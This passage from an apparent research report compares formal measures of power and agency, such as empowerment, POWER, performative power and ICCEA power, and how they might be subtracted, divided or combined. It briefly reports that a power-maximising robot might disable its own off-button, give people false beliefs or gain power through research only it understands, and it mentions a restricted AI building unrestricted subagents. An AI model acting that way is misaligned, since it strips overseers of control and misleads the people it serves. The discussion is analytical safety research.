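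The maximum in the formula matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of a system with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the system chose among them uniformly, the result would carry only about 0.08 bits, even though the system can choose either state. The distribution that maximizes the information uses the last action half the time and gives 1 bit. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, points out that even a system that seeks empowerment acts on a different distribution. Empowerment therefore depends on what the system could do, regardless of what it does, as a measure of capacity should.

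The original definition fits this idea of power less well in two other respects. First, it counts only effects that the system can later observe, so blindfolding a robot would reduce its empowerment even if it could still break the furniture. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by using a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. For AI safety, the natural choice is the parts people care about, whether or not the system can observe them.

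Second, the original formula requires the system to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to decide which way round to wire a lamp's switch. Anyone who can see the lamp can turn it on or off as they like. But the lamp's final state carries no information about the switch position unless the wiring is known, so the formula gives 0 bits. Abel and colleagues describe a later version by Capdepuy (2011) that lets the system respond to what it observes and adds up the information at every step. This version gives 1 bit, which seems right.

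#### Outcomes that nobody cares about

A more serious limitation is that empowerment doesn't account for which outcomes matter. A machine that can arrange a tray of sand in a billion patterns has about 30 bits of empowerment, while a ruler whose only choice is between war and peace has 1 bit.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how using empowerment as a measure of power could mislead an AI assistant whose task is to empower someone. The person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can offer one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, and empowerment is 9 bits. The second lets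 the person attain any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories and about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore offer the useless switches, and adding more switches widens the gap in empowerment between the two interfaces.

This example is deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal, so none was irrelevant. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by how easily a person could attain the goals. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.58. Empowerment is thus a rough guide to the ability to attain goals under these favourable conditions, but it can fail completely under less favourable ones.

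### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the measure without asking which goal the system has. They start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and represent each goal by a reward function R that assigns a number to every state. V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward that any policy could earn starting from state s, when a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. POWER averages this over a distribution D of reward functions:

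POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E_(R∼D) [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the system is already in s and cannot change that. The weights on the later rewards add up to γ + γ² + … = γ / (1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

For a simple example, take a room with n exits, each leading to a different end state that the system can never leave. The rewards of the end states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. There is no discounting (γ approaches 1), so it doesn't matter how long the system takes to get out. Whatever the goal, an optimal policy heads for the end state with the highest reward, and POWER is therefore the expected maximum of n uniform draws. The probability that all n draws fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected maximum is

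∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n / (n + 1).

| Exits | POWER | Empowerment over the choice of exit, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 |

A system with a single exit has no control over where it ends up, but its POWER is 0.5, because a randomly chosen goal assigns that exit a reward of 0.5 on average. So a system can have POWER well above 0 without having any control. POWER also rises much more slowly than empowerment once there are many exits. This is reasonable, since a system that can already choose among ten outcomes will usually find one that suits its goal well.

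POWER also accounts for how long a system can maintain an outcome. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the system can stay where it is or visit a second state, from which it must return immediately. Without discounting, its POWER is 7/12, or about 0.58, which is between the 0.5 of a dead end and the 0.67 of a position from which it could settle in either of two states.

#### The choice of goals

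In principle, POWER can distinguish useful outcomes from useless ones, but only through the distribution D. With independent uniform rewards, every arrangement of the sand is as likely to be the goal as any other state, and the sand machine's POWER is almost 1. Its POWER is low only if D makes the arrangement of the sand irrelevant to most goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution. A distribution that puts all its weight on reaching a dead end gives that dead end the greatest possible POWER. Their theorems about power-seeking compare states across most distributions, so they don't rely on any single one.

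Measured power also depends on what the modeller counts as one state. If the modeller describes one exit as two, because the system can choose whether the room beyond is lit or dark, n goes up by 1 and empowerment also rises. Any measure that counts outcomes has this problem to some extent, so comparisons between different models of the world are unreliable even when comparisons within one model are sound.

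#### Optimal play

Turner and colleagues define POWER using optimal policies, though they relax this in an appendix. POWER therefore describes a position and leaves out the skill of whoever holds it. A beginner and a grandmaster have the same POWER at the same chessboard. If the position contains a forced win in forty moves, both count as able to win, although the beginner would probably never find it.

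POWER assumes optimal play, which helps separate power from agency. If it depended on how well the holder plays, it would include competence, which is one of the things that make a system look goal-directed. But optimal play also presupposes perfect knowledge. By this definition, someone standing in front of a safe without knowing the combination has the power to open it, because one of the available sequences of turns would do so. Empowerment has the same feature. Whether that person "could" open the safe depends partly on what the word means, and ordinary usage seems to allow either answer. A bank assessing the risk of theft would want to know separately how the safe works and what the thief knows.

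### Performative power

To calculate empowerment or POWER, one needs a model of everything the system could do and what would follow. Nobody has such a model of a large company. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that investigators could estimate from data, with digital platforms and competition law in mind. Let U be a population of participants, such as the viewers of a video site, and let F be a set of changes that the firm could make to its algorithm. For each participant u, z(u) describes current behaviour and z_f(u) describes what it would be after the change f. Performative power is

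P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ_u E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ],

where "sup" means the largest value (or the limit that the values approach) and dist is a chosen measure of distance, such as the difference in hours watched. In words, it is the average change in behaviour that the firm could cause with its most disruptive option. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic service that can alter traffic patterns by changing the predictions it publishes.

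Because P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single change gives a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues apply this to an existing study of search advertising, which found that showing an advertisement in the first position instead of the second gained it 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of 21 per cent on the second position's rate of about 0.023. If what one user sees doesn't affect what another clicks on, the search engine's performative power over clicks is at least 0.0048. This estimate doesn't require defining the market or finding out what the firm wanted.

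The measure also bounds how much a firm could gain by steering people. A firm that wants to predict its users' behaviour accurately can either learn from existing data or steer users by choosing an algorithm that pushes them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can improve on learning by at most 4LP, where L is the most that the firm's prediction error can change per unit of change in the data. When P is close to 0, steering has little advantage over learning.

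Performative power measures how far a firm could move people, not how many different outcomes it could bring about. A platform that could only carry on or shut down might have a great deal of performative power, since a shutdown would change everybody's habits, but that single decision gives it at most 1 bit of empowerment. A large distance also does not imply that the firm could move people where it wants them, or that they would be worse off there. Hardt and colleagues treat power and harm as distinct, and suggest using the measure to flag situations for further investigation. The result depends heavily on the investigator's choice of F and dist. An investigator who leaves the firm's most effective change out of F will underestimate its power.

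### When other agents respond

The room with exits had nobody else in it. Now suppose it has three exits and a guard who always locks one of them.

If the guard chooses at random which exit to lock, two remain, and POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.67. If the guard knows the system's goal and always locks the best exit, the system gets the second-highest of three uniform draws, which averages 0.5, the same as with a single exit, even though two are open. A helpful guard who left all three open and unlocked a fourth would raise POWER to 0.8. The system's body, actions and skill are the same in every case, so calculating its POWER requires specifying the guard's policy. Similarly, the policy of the assistant with the two interfaces determined whether the person had 9 bits of empowerment or 3.7.

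The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager et al., 2025) quotes this definition but gives more attention to the opposite case, in which people have power because they can rely on others to bring about what they want. Both kinds of power are relevant to a citizen who takes command of an army. The commander's power consists almost entirely of the soldiers' disposition to obey. If they would refuse an order to fire on a crowd, the commander does not have the power to make that happen, even if no one ever learns that they would refuse.

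Competition can remove power altogether. Hardt and colleagues analyse firms that accept or reject users, who make an effort to qualify. A monopolist can demand more effort from its users, up to the point where they would be better off with their alternatives. But if two firms offer perfect substitutes, each has a performative power of 0 in equilibrium. A firm that demanded more would lose its users to the other, and neither can demand less without making a loss. The result depends on users switching instantly and without expense or effort, which few real users do. In another of their models, many firms share the users equally, and each has only a small amount of power. If the firms collude, together they have the power of a monopolist. Measuring each firm separately, on the assumption that the others would carry on as before, would miss this.

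POWER is also harder to measure when the other agents respond strategically. The guard's best policy may depend on the prisoner's, and vice versa. Game theorists look for equilibria, in which neither would gain by changing policy alone, but a game can have several. The prisoner may have more POWER in one equilibrium than in another, and nothing about the room determines which equilibrium is correct.

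### Power that people can actually use

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a measure for AI systems whose objective would be to increase human power. They want it to reflect what people could really achieve given their knowledge, their mistakes and the behaviour of others. They call it ICCEA power, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power, and describe it as roughly the number of goals a person can freely choose to reach. The calculation has three steps:

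1. List the possible goals. Each goal g is a set of states, and the person attains it by reaching one of them.
2. For each goal, estimate the probability V(s, g) that the person would attain it from state s if they pursued it. The estimate uses a model of the person, who acts partly from habit and partly by imperfect calculation, and has possibly mistaken beliefs about what others will do.
3. Combine the probabilities into the person's power, W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ, where ζ is greater than 1.

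Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as their empowerment. The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person can choose between two coins, and each coin leads to one of two outcomes that the other can't produce. An observer who saw the outcome would know which coin the person chose, so empowerment is 1 bit. But the person has at best an even chance of attaining any one of the four outcomes. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham favour, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so the person's power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. This seems closer to what people mean by power than empowerment's 1 bit.

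The measure also accounts for the difficulty of choosing among too many options. The parameter β describes how reliably a person picks the right option for their goal. With k options, one of them right, the chance of picking it is e^β / (e^β + k − 1). Heitzig and Potham calculate that power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options, which give the person about 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, the person's power drops to about 1.5 bits, while empowerment rises to 6.6 bits.

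What the person knows about other agents matters in the same way. A robot might intend to respond helpfully to each of several unlabelled buttons, but someone who doesn't know what each button does can't choose the response they want. Heitzig and Potham therefore have the robot assume that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. The robot can then increase human power by labelling the buttons and committing to the labels. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the reverse case, an interface that gives people what they want nine times in ten until somebody swaps the outcomes. If people keep using it as before, they never get what they want. POWER and empowerment would not change after the swap, since people could in principle press the other button. On a measure that models how people behave, they lose all their power over these outcomes.

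Heitzig and Potham turn individual power into a long-term objective by combining it across people and over time, giving most weight to the people who have the least. With the settings they choose, if someone loses their last choice between two options, no gain to a person who already has at least that much power can make up for it. This weighting is a moral judgement and not a fact about how much power people have, so one could accept the measure of individual power and reject the way of combining it.

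They tested the objective in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. They also identify undesirable incentives. The robot might disable a button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help, or give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain their goals. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

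*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula for individual power from explicit conditions. For example, adding a goal that the person cannot reach must leave power unchanged. Another condition is that power must add up across unconnected situations, which is why the formula contains a logarithm. The paper also proves that this power is at least as great as empowerment in a one-step problem where the person is fully rational, ζ = 1 and every end state is a goal. The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes.

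Teaching the beginner to play chess increases the beginner's power by this kind of measure but leaves POWER unchanged. The difference matters for an AI system whose job is to help people, because teaching is a form of help. But the measure combines power with competence, which makes it harder to tell how much of someone's power comes from their position. It also depends on a model of what the person would do to pursue each possible goal. Heitzig and Potham worry that a system could learn a convenient but inaccurate model, which might overstate people's power.

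### Affecting and being affected

All these measures concern an agent's effects on the world. Abel and colleagues add a measure of the world's effects on the agent, which they call plasticity. They define it as the greatest amount of information that can flow from an agent's observations to its actions over a given set of environments, so a machine that always does the same thing has zero plasticity.

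The definition of plasticity mirrors that of empowerment. An agent turns a history of observations and actions into the next action, and an environment turns such a history into the next observation, so the two are mathematically interchangeable. An agent's plasticity in an environment therefore equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment. A larger pile of chips gives Alice more possible bets, and so more empowerment, and gives Bob more to respond to.

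Abel and colleagues then prove that a given agent in a given environment cannot maximize both empowerment and plasticity over the same period, because their sum cannot exceed a limit that depends on the length of the period and the numbers of possible actions and observations. They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever's control over the light gradually increases along the row and is complete in the last room. The mouse learns most in the first room and can learn nothing new from the light in the last.

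The theorem concerns the information an agent sends and receives through its actual behaviour, whereas empowerment is a capacity, defined as a maximum over possible behaviours. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a powerful system must be insensitive to its surroundings. An agent can also alternate between periods of watching and acting.

This actual flow of information is not a good measure of influence either. If a bulldozer follows a fixed program and flattens a village, its actions were certain in advance, so they carry no information and the flow is 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a similar point about a person who pursues a known goal by a deterministic policy. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that plasticity is likewise 0 in any deterministic environment. A chess program playing a deterministic opponent would have no plasticity, even if it answered every move brilliantly,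 because the opponent could not have replied differently. Abel and colleagues suggest that a variant based on the agent's memory or beliefs could avoid this.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. Agency in this sense doesn't require a goal. A program that answered every message by returning its words in random order would be an agent, because it would react to people and affect what they wrote next. The proposal also makes some power a condition of agency, so a chess program whose moves no longer reached the board would stop being an agent, even if it kept choosing moves to win.

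## Subtracting power from agency, and other ways to combine them

If some power is a condition of agency, as Abel and his co-authors speculate, nobody can remove it from agency completely. A comment under *Detecting agents and subagents* proposes defining relative agency as agency minus power, because strong means inflate a system's measured agency and one might want to correct for this. The same comment objects that the post really defined powerful things. The commenter describes the ideas as incomplete and offers the subtraction only as one thing people could try. Other writers divide by resources, multiply agency by power, or decline to produce a single number.

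### The post and the comment

The post belongs to a series of AI control ideas indexed in *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2015). The post starts from the worry that an agent could be hard to find. Someone could easily hide one in the natural movements of the solar system or in internet traffic, and searchers would struggle even to define what they were looking for. A superintelligent AI with a major impact should be easier to detect, because its creation matters so much to what happens next.

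The post defines "matters" more precisely by imagining an agent that only gathers resources. This agent receives every detail of a slice of space and time but can pass only limited information to an active copy of itself. Whatever it passes on counts as important, which would almost certainly include the existence of a rival. Another version considers which bits of the world the agent would prefer to change if it could change only a few.

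The post also proposes a way to detect subagents, which are agents that another agent creates. A powerful subagent is strong evidence of a powerful creator, so learning about both should be worth less than the separate values of learning about each would suggest. If the creator is still in control, changing its goals would still make a big difference, which the test could also show. Detecting subagents matters for safety because a restricted AI might build a helper without the restrictions. A follow-up post, *The subagent problem is really hard*, calls the problem "the core failure of many ideas for AI control".

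The post's detector is meant to find systems that are about to change the world. Subtracting power would make it worse at this, because a superintelligent AI could have so much power that the subtraction cancelled most of its measured agency. The commenter instead wanted a definition that picks out agents whether or not they are important.

The comment begins with descriptions. A good description is unusually accurate for its complexity, as "spherical" is for the shape of the Earth. To judge a description of one part of a system, one adds a perfect description of everything else and asks how good the resulting description of the whole is. The definitions are then:

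- **Agency:** the degree to which good models of a subsystem predict its behaviour "in terms of high-level effects on the world around".
- **Power:** how far a subsystem "has large effects" on the larger systems that contain it.
- **Relative agency:** agency minus power.

The commenter admits that the definition of agency replaces one difficult concept with several imprecise ones, but thinks these are easier to work with. The comment deliberately gives no formulas. Its definition of agency is close to Dennett's criterion. Its definition of power is closer to influence, because it covers the effects a subsystem has rather than those it could have, so an avalanche has a great deal of power and a commander who never gives an order may have very little.

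The commenter claims that very simple systems cannot have much agency, because if the whole system has a short description, referring to its motives can't improve that description much. This fits the thermostat, but it relies on measuring complexity by length alone. A chess program that examined every possible continuation before each move would be short to write, though far too slow to run. Its code would describe its play briefly and with perfect accuracy, yet anyone predicting a game would do much better by assuming that the program wants to win. If the time needed to make a prediction also counts, as Orseau and colleagues suggest for devices, a very simple system can have a lot of agency.

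The commenter also observes that some systems have high agency only in certain environments. A chess program has high agency when somebody connects it to a game whose outcome people care about, and low agency otherwise. Similarly, part of an AI may lose its agency if someone cuts it off from its tools. The condition that people care about the outcome seems odd, since their interest doesn't change how the program plays. The rest follows from the definition, because if a program has no effects, an observer can't use its effects to predict it. Subtracting power from agency doesn't help, because when somebody disconnects the program, both fall to about zero, and so does the difference, although the program's aim is unchanged.

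The worry about armies leads to the subtraction. Giving someone an army increases their agency under the comment's definition, and the commenter isn't sure whether this is desirable. The way the comment judges descriptions suggests why agency increases. Knowing that a private citizen wants to capture a neighbouring town helps to predict what one person will do. If the citizen commands an army, the same knowledge helps to predict the movements of thousands of soldiers and the fate of the town, so it improves the description of the whole much more.

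### What subtraction would leave

The best case for relative agency is that it could isolate what a system would keep if its means changed. Let D be the part of measured agency that comes from the system's disposition to pursue goals, and M the part that comes from its means. If measured agency is the sum

A = D + M,

and the measure of power is exactly M, then subtracting it leaves D. The citizen would get the same score before and after taking command. A number like this would be very useful for AI systems, whose users can give them new tools and permissions at any time. An evaluator could test a system in a confined setting and know that the result would still apply outside it.

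This case needs the two quantities to share a unit, and the comment doesn't give one. Some formal measures don't share one either. MEG is in bits, whereas POWER is an average reward and performative power might be in hours of video watched. Empowerment is also in bits, so one can subtract it from MEG, but the two measure different things. MEG measures the evidence that a system's choices serve a goal, and empowerment measures how much information its choices could convey to its later observations. MEG also adds up over decisions. If a mouse finds the cheese ten times in a row, its MEG is ten times as large as after one trial, but its empowerment over where it ends up in each trial stays the same. Whether the difference is positive or negative could therefore depend on how many trials someone watched.

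Subtracting empowerment from MEG gives strange results even if both measures cover a single decision. Suppose a system chooses among n actions and each reliably leads to a different outcome. Its empowerment is log₂ n bits and its MEG is at most log₂ n bits, so the difference is never positive. A system that pursues its goal perfectly scores 0, as does a rock, which has no options. A system that pursues its goal well but makes some mistakes has a negative score, which is lower than the rock's.

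The difference also changes with the system's means, which the subtraction should prevent. A mouse that always heads for the square where cheese is more likely has a MEG of 1 bit. On a dry floor, its empowerment over its position is also 1 bit, so the difference is 0. On the icy floor, its empowerment falls to about 0.19 bits, so the difference rises to 0.81. The mouse appears more agentic on ice even though it wants the same thing and makes the same choice. Here the subtraction overcorrects, because the mouse's measured agency never included the power that the formula removes.

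This points to a problem with the assumption that power contributes additively. An army does little to make goals explain the behaviour of someone who has no plans for it, but a lot for someone who wants to conquer a town. That suggests that the two factors interact, perhaps as a product. If A = D × M, subtracting M gives

A − M = M(D − 1),

which still depends on M. Dividing by M would recover D. So would subtracting logarithms, since log A − log M = log D, which is the same correction in another form. Whether to subtract or divide therefore depends on how the chosen measure of agency responds to a change in means, and one would have to find this out first.

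One could avoid some of these difficulties by measuring agency and power in many systems, finding the typical agency at each level of power, and defining a system's relative agency as how far it is above or below the typical value for its power. This removes the need for a common unit, and the data determine how much weight power gets. But the score depends on which other systems are in the sample. And if goal-directed systems tend to acquire power, correcting for power will also remove from the score some of the agency that led them to acquire it.

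#### Negative values

An avalanche has large effects and no goals, so by the comment's definitions its relative agency should be strongly negative. A pebble at rest has neither, so it scores about zero. The pebble therefore ranks above the avalanche in agency, which makes little sense because neither pursues anything. The pebble might even outrank a logistics system that has modest goals and an enormous effect on a country's food supply.

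A negative value is easier to interpret as a comparison, meaning that the system's effects are larger than its agency would lead one to expect. This might be useful for the logistics system, where the main danger is probably an accident or a breakdown. But someone must first decide how much power normally goes with a given amount of agency. Otherwise, the point at which the two are equal is arbitrary, and so is the sign.

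#### Competence

Suppose two generals have identical armies and want to capture the same town, but one is much more skilful. If power is a capacity, they have equal power, and subtracting it from agency leaves their difference in skill. Relative agency would then combine goal-directedness and competence.

If power means actual effects, as it does in the comment, the better general probably has more of it, because that general is more likely to take the town. Subtracting power then removes some of the difference in skill, but it also removes some of what it was supposed to keep. A general determined to take the town will have larger effects than one who stays in barracks with no particular aim, so the determined general will lose more in the subtraction. Capacity therefore seems the better term to subtract, though subtracting it leaves competence in the result.

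Abel and colleagues define agency as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Under that definition, subtracting power would remove part of agency itself. A more direct way to learn what a system would keep if its means changed is to give different systems the same means, or one system different means, and compare what they do. The intervention test already works this way. This is harder than subtracting one number from another, but it doesn't require guessing how power and agency combine.

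### Dividing by resources

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, begins with a different quantity and corrects it by division. His example is a friend who drives him to the airport. He can't predict the friend's next turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To measure this, one ranks the possible outcomes by preference (say, how soon they reach the airport) and chooses a baseline probability for each, such as the probability that it would come about if the friend turned at random at every junction. Optimisation power is then

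OP = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the actual one),

where P is the baseline probability. If there are ten junctions with two roads at each, a random driver has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely routes. If only the friend's route gets there so quickly, the friend has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If four of the routes are at least as quick, it is 8 bits.

This formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so no one has to decide how much better one outcome is than another. But the friend might score highly because of a strong wish to arrive on time, good knowledge of the roads, a fast car or luck, and the score doesn't separate these. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page, lists hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities as a possible sign of agency. Whether hitting the target shows agency depends on which of these factors explains it.

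Yudkowsky's correction is to divide optimisation power by the resources used:

efficiency = OP / resources used.

He proposes this ratio as part of an account of intelligence. Once somebody has chosen the preference ranking, the ratio measures how much a system achieves with the resources it uses, which is mostly a matter of competence.

The ratio doesn't give the same score to systems that differ only in their resources. For example, a crude optimiser might draw N outcomes at random from the baseline and keep the best. If there are no ties, its average optimisation power is (1 + ½ + … + 1/N) / ln 2 bits.

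| Random tries | Average optimisation power, in bits | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 4.88 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 | 0.011 |

The method is the same in every row, but its efficiency falls by a factor of more than a hundred. Each additional bit requires the system to hit a target half as large, which takes about twice as many tries. A well-resourced system can therefore look inefficient merely because it went on trying for longer. (The first row also shows that a single random choice has a positive score on average, so a few bits of optimisation power are no evidence of a goal.)

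Resources used are also different from power held. If a town surrenders as soon as it sees an army outside, the commander has achieved a lot and used very little, so efficiency is high. The town surrendered mostly because of the army, but the ratio leaves the army out because it did no fighting. Efficiency also depends on which resource is measured. One chess program might need less time than another but more electricity.

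### Multiplying agency by power

*Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority*, part of an online framework for deciding what to delegate to AI systems, treats power as something that makes agency matter more. It scores agency by how well the best simple utility function explains a system's behaviour, and power by how well the system could achieve an average goal if it acted optimally. It then multiplies them:

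effective capability = power × agency,

delegation risk = effective capability × misalignment.

Misalignment here means how far the system's objectives diverge from the interests of the people it acts for. The framework illustrates the effect of multiplication well, but it includes no measurements to support these formulas and acknowledges that reliable ways to measure agency don't yet exist.

Unlike subtraction, multiplication doesn't require agency and power to be measured in the same unit. But each measure needs a meaningful zero, because the product should be zero when either agency or power is absent. Average achievable reward doesn't have one. The system with a single exit has a POWER of 0.5, so its effective capability would come out as half its agency score. The measure would first have to be rescaled so that it is zero when the system can't change anything.

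The product measures how much a system could bring about by pursuing its goals. This makes sense for an AI that might try to seize power, since it would need both the goals and the means. But the product is a poor measure of risk in general. The framework recommends "strong tools", which combine high power with low agency, partly because the formula gives them a low risk. The logistics system would count as a strong tool, but multiplying by agency gives almost no weight to the danger of it breaking down.

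Like any single score, the product of power and agency also doesn't show which factor is large. On scales from 0 to 1, a logistics system with power 0.9 and agency 0.05 scores 0.045, and so does a chess program with power 0.05 and agency 0.9.

The framework may also count power twice, by including it in agency and then multiplying agency by power. It classes heavily constrained systems as low in agency, on the grounds that they are too limited to optimise meaningfully. One component of agency it suggests is the probability that the system reaches a goal, divided by the probability that a random process does. A faster car would usually raise the driver's chance of reaching the airport on time, and so raise this ratio unless the random process gets the faster car as well.

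As a practical alternative, the framework suggests a weighted sum with an extra term:

α · power + β · agency + γ · power × agency.

Relative agency is the special case in which α = −1, β = 1 and γ = 0. The framework is meant to measure capability, so it would presumably give power a positive weight, while the commenter gives it a negative weight to remove it. Both choices could be right, because the weights depend on what someone wants to know about a system. Measuring the system more carefully wouldn't settle what they should be.

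### Keeping a profile

Instead of combining agency and power, one can report several dimensions separately. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so.
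- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time in order to achieve a goal, or its predictions cover a long period.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to enter the queries, choose and read the papers, and write the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and do the rest. The profile is meant to identify systems likely to cause harms that their developers did not foresee or could not fully control. Counting impact is reasonable for that purpose, because a system that acts without a human in between leaves people less chance to catch a mistake.

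Directness is different from power, though. A program that turns on one lamp without asking anyone has a very direct but tiny impact, while an adviser whose recommendations a president always follows has an indirect impact that could be enormous. The range of a system's effects also seems to matter in this account. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but lack agency, because they operate strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. That reason is partly about how little else the robots could bring about.

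*Understanding Artificial Agency*, a philosophy paper by Dung, proposes a profile of agency with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. A system is autonomous if it starts its own behaviour, and more so if it relies on what it has learned instead of what its designer built in. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which on his account requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons. Efficacy, which he takes from Chan and colleagues, is the extent to which a system's goal-directed behaviour affects the world without someone else's help. A system lacks efficacy if a human carries out every action using information from it, has low efficacy if it acts under human supervision or only in a virtual world, and has high efficacy if it can act successfully on the physical world by itself.

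Dung applies this to people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate with their eyes but cannot otherwise move. He concludes that they are agents and score highly on every other dimension, but that their lack of efficacy diminishes their agency. One could say instead that they have lost power but their agency is intact. Bloom and Leventov, on a forum's wiki page about agency, take a view closer to Dung's. They say that someone might lack agency for external reasons, such as a child who is given no freedom to act. The disagreement is partly about words, but it could affect what people conclude. Dung hopes that his account will help to show whether agency contributes to moral status. If it does, and efficacy is part of agency, then paralysis could lower someone's moral status, which would be disturbing. A profile at least allows a reader to set efficacy aside when considering moral status.

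A third profile comes from an Alignment Forum post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who look at agency in terms of causes and effects. They interpret agency as goal-directedness, but two of their eight dimensions are close to power. Degrees of freedom are the options a system can choose between, and influence is how much its behaviour affects the world. They point to measures of influence such as channel capacity, performative power and power in Markov decision processes. Four more dimensions concern adaptation: how quickly a system adapts, how effectively, to which changes in its environment, and to which changes in its goals. The last two are coherence, meaning how similar a system's goal is from one decision to another, and self-preservation.

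They illustrate the difference this makes with AlphaGo, which is more coherent than a human but has far fewer degrees of freedom. They treat adaptation as the most important feature of goal-directed agents, and include influence because an agent's behaviour must have consequences to be relevant. That is a good reason to care about influence, but not obviously a reason to count it as part of goal-directedness. They choose not to call a completely paralysed person an agent, since they use the term for systems that act.

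The profiles can give different results for the same system. On Dung's account, a language model that only produces text has no efficacy, because it affects the world only when a person reads the text and acts on it. In the causal profile, the model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users. Releasing it to the public would greatly increase its influence but give it no efficacy. Efficacy concerns whether a system's effects depend on people acting on its output, while influence concerns how large those effects are, though both might be called "impact".

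Profiles avoid the problems of units and weights, and a reader interested only in goals can ignore the other entries. But many systems can no longer be ranked against each other. Dung accepts this, and doesn't assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency. Without weights, we can safely say that one system has more agency than another only if it is ahead on every dimension. If the k dimensions were independent and there were no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems would be ahead on all of them is 2^(1−k). That is one in 8 for Chan's four characteristics, one in 16 for Dung's five and one in 128 for the eight causal dimensions.

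The real chances are probably higher, because the dimensions are unlikely to be independent. A commenter on *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* notes that an advanced system may plan how to improve its own situational awareness, which ties that awareness to the system's goals and to its ability to carry out plans. The commenter therefore expects components that have adapted to one another to work better than an arbitrary combination. MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether there is a set of independent dimensions from which all the others could be derived. They also suggest that influence, adaptation and coherence might each set an upper limit on a system's overall goal-directedness. If so, a system with very little influence could not be very goal-directed, however persistently it tried, and subtracting its power would not reveal any more goal-directedness.

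## A worked example with doors

Suppose a system faces n doors, each leading to a different outcome. It knows what is behind each door and has one favourite outcome. It opens the door to that outcome with probability p, and otherwise opens one of the other doors at random. Changing the system's means (the number of doors) and its reliability (p) separately shows how each affects agency minus power. The example uses MEG as a stand-in for the original proposal's "agency" and empowerment for its "power". The example and its arithmetic are this report's own.

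### Doors that always work

Without noise, empowerment is log₂ n bits. To calculate MEG, give the favourite outcome a utility of 1 and all the others 0. For any level of success, the most random policy opens the favourite's door with probability

exp(β) / (exp(β) + n − 1)

and divides the remaining probability equally among the other doors. This is exactly how the system behaves, so some β reproduces it perfectly. For p = 0.9, that β is ln 9 (about 2.20) with two doors and ln 135 (about 4.91) with sixteen. Since the fit is perfect, MEG is the entropy of a uniform choice minus the entropy H of the actual choice:

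MEG = log₂ n − H, where H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ [(1 − p) / (n − 1)].

At p = 0.9, H is 0.469 bits with two doors and 0.860 bits with sixteen. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, and dividing their figures by 0.693 converts them to bits.

| Doors | Choice of door | Empowerment (bits) | MEG (bits) | MEG − empowerment (bits) | MEG ÷ empowerment |
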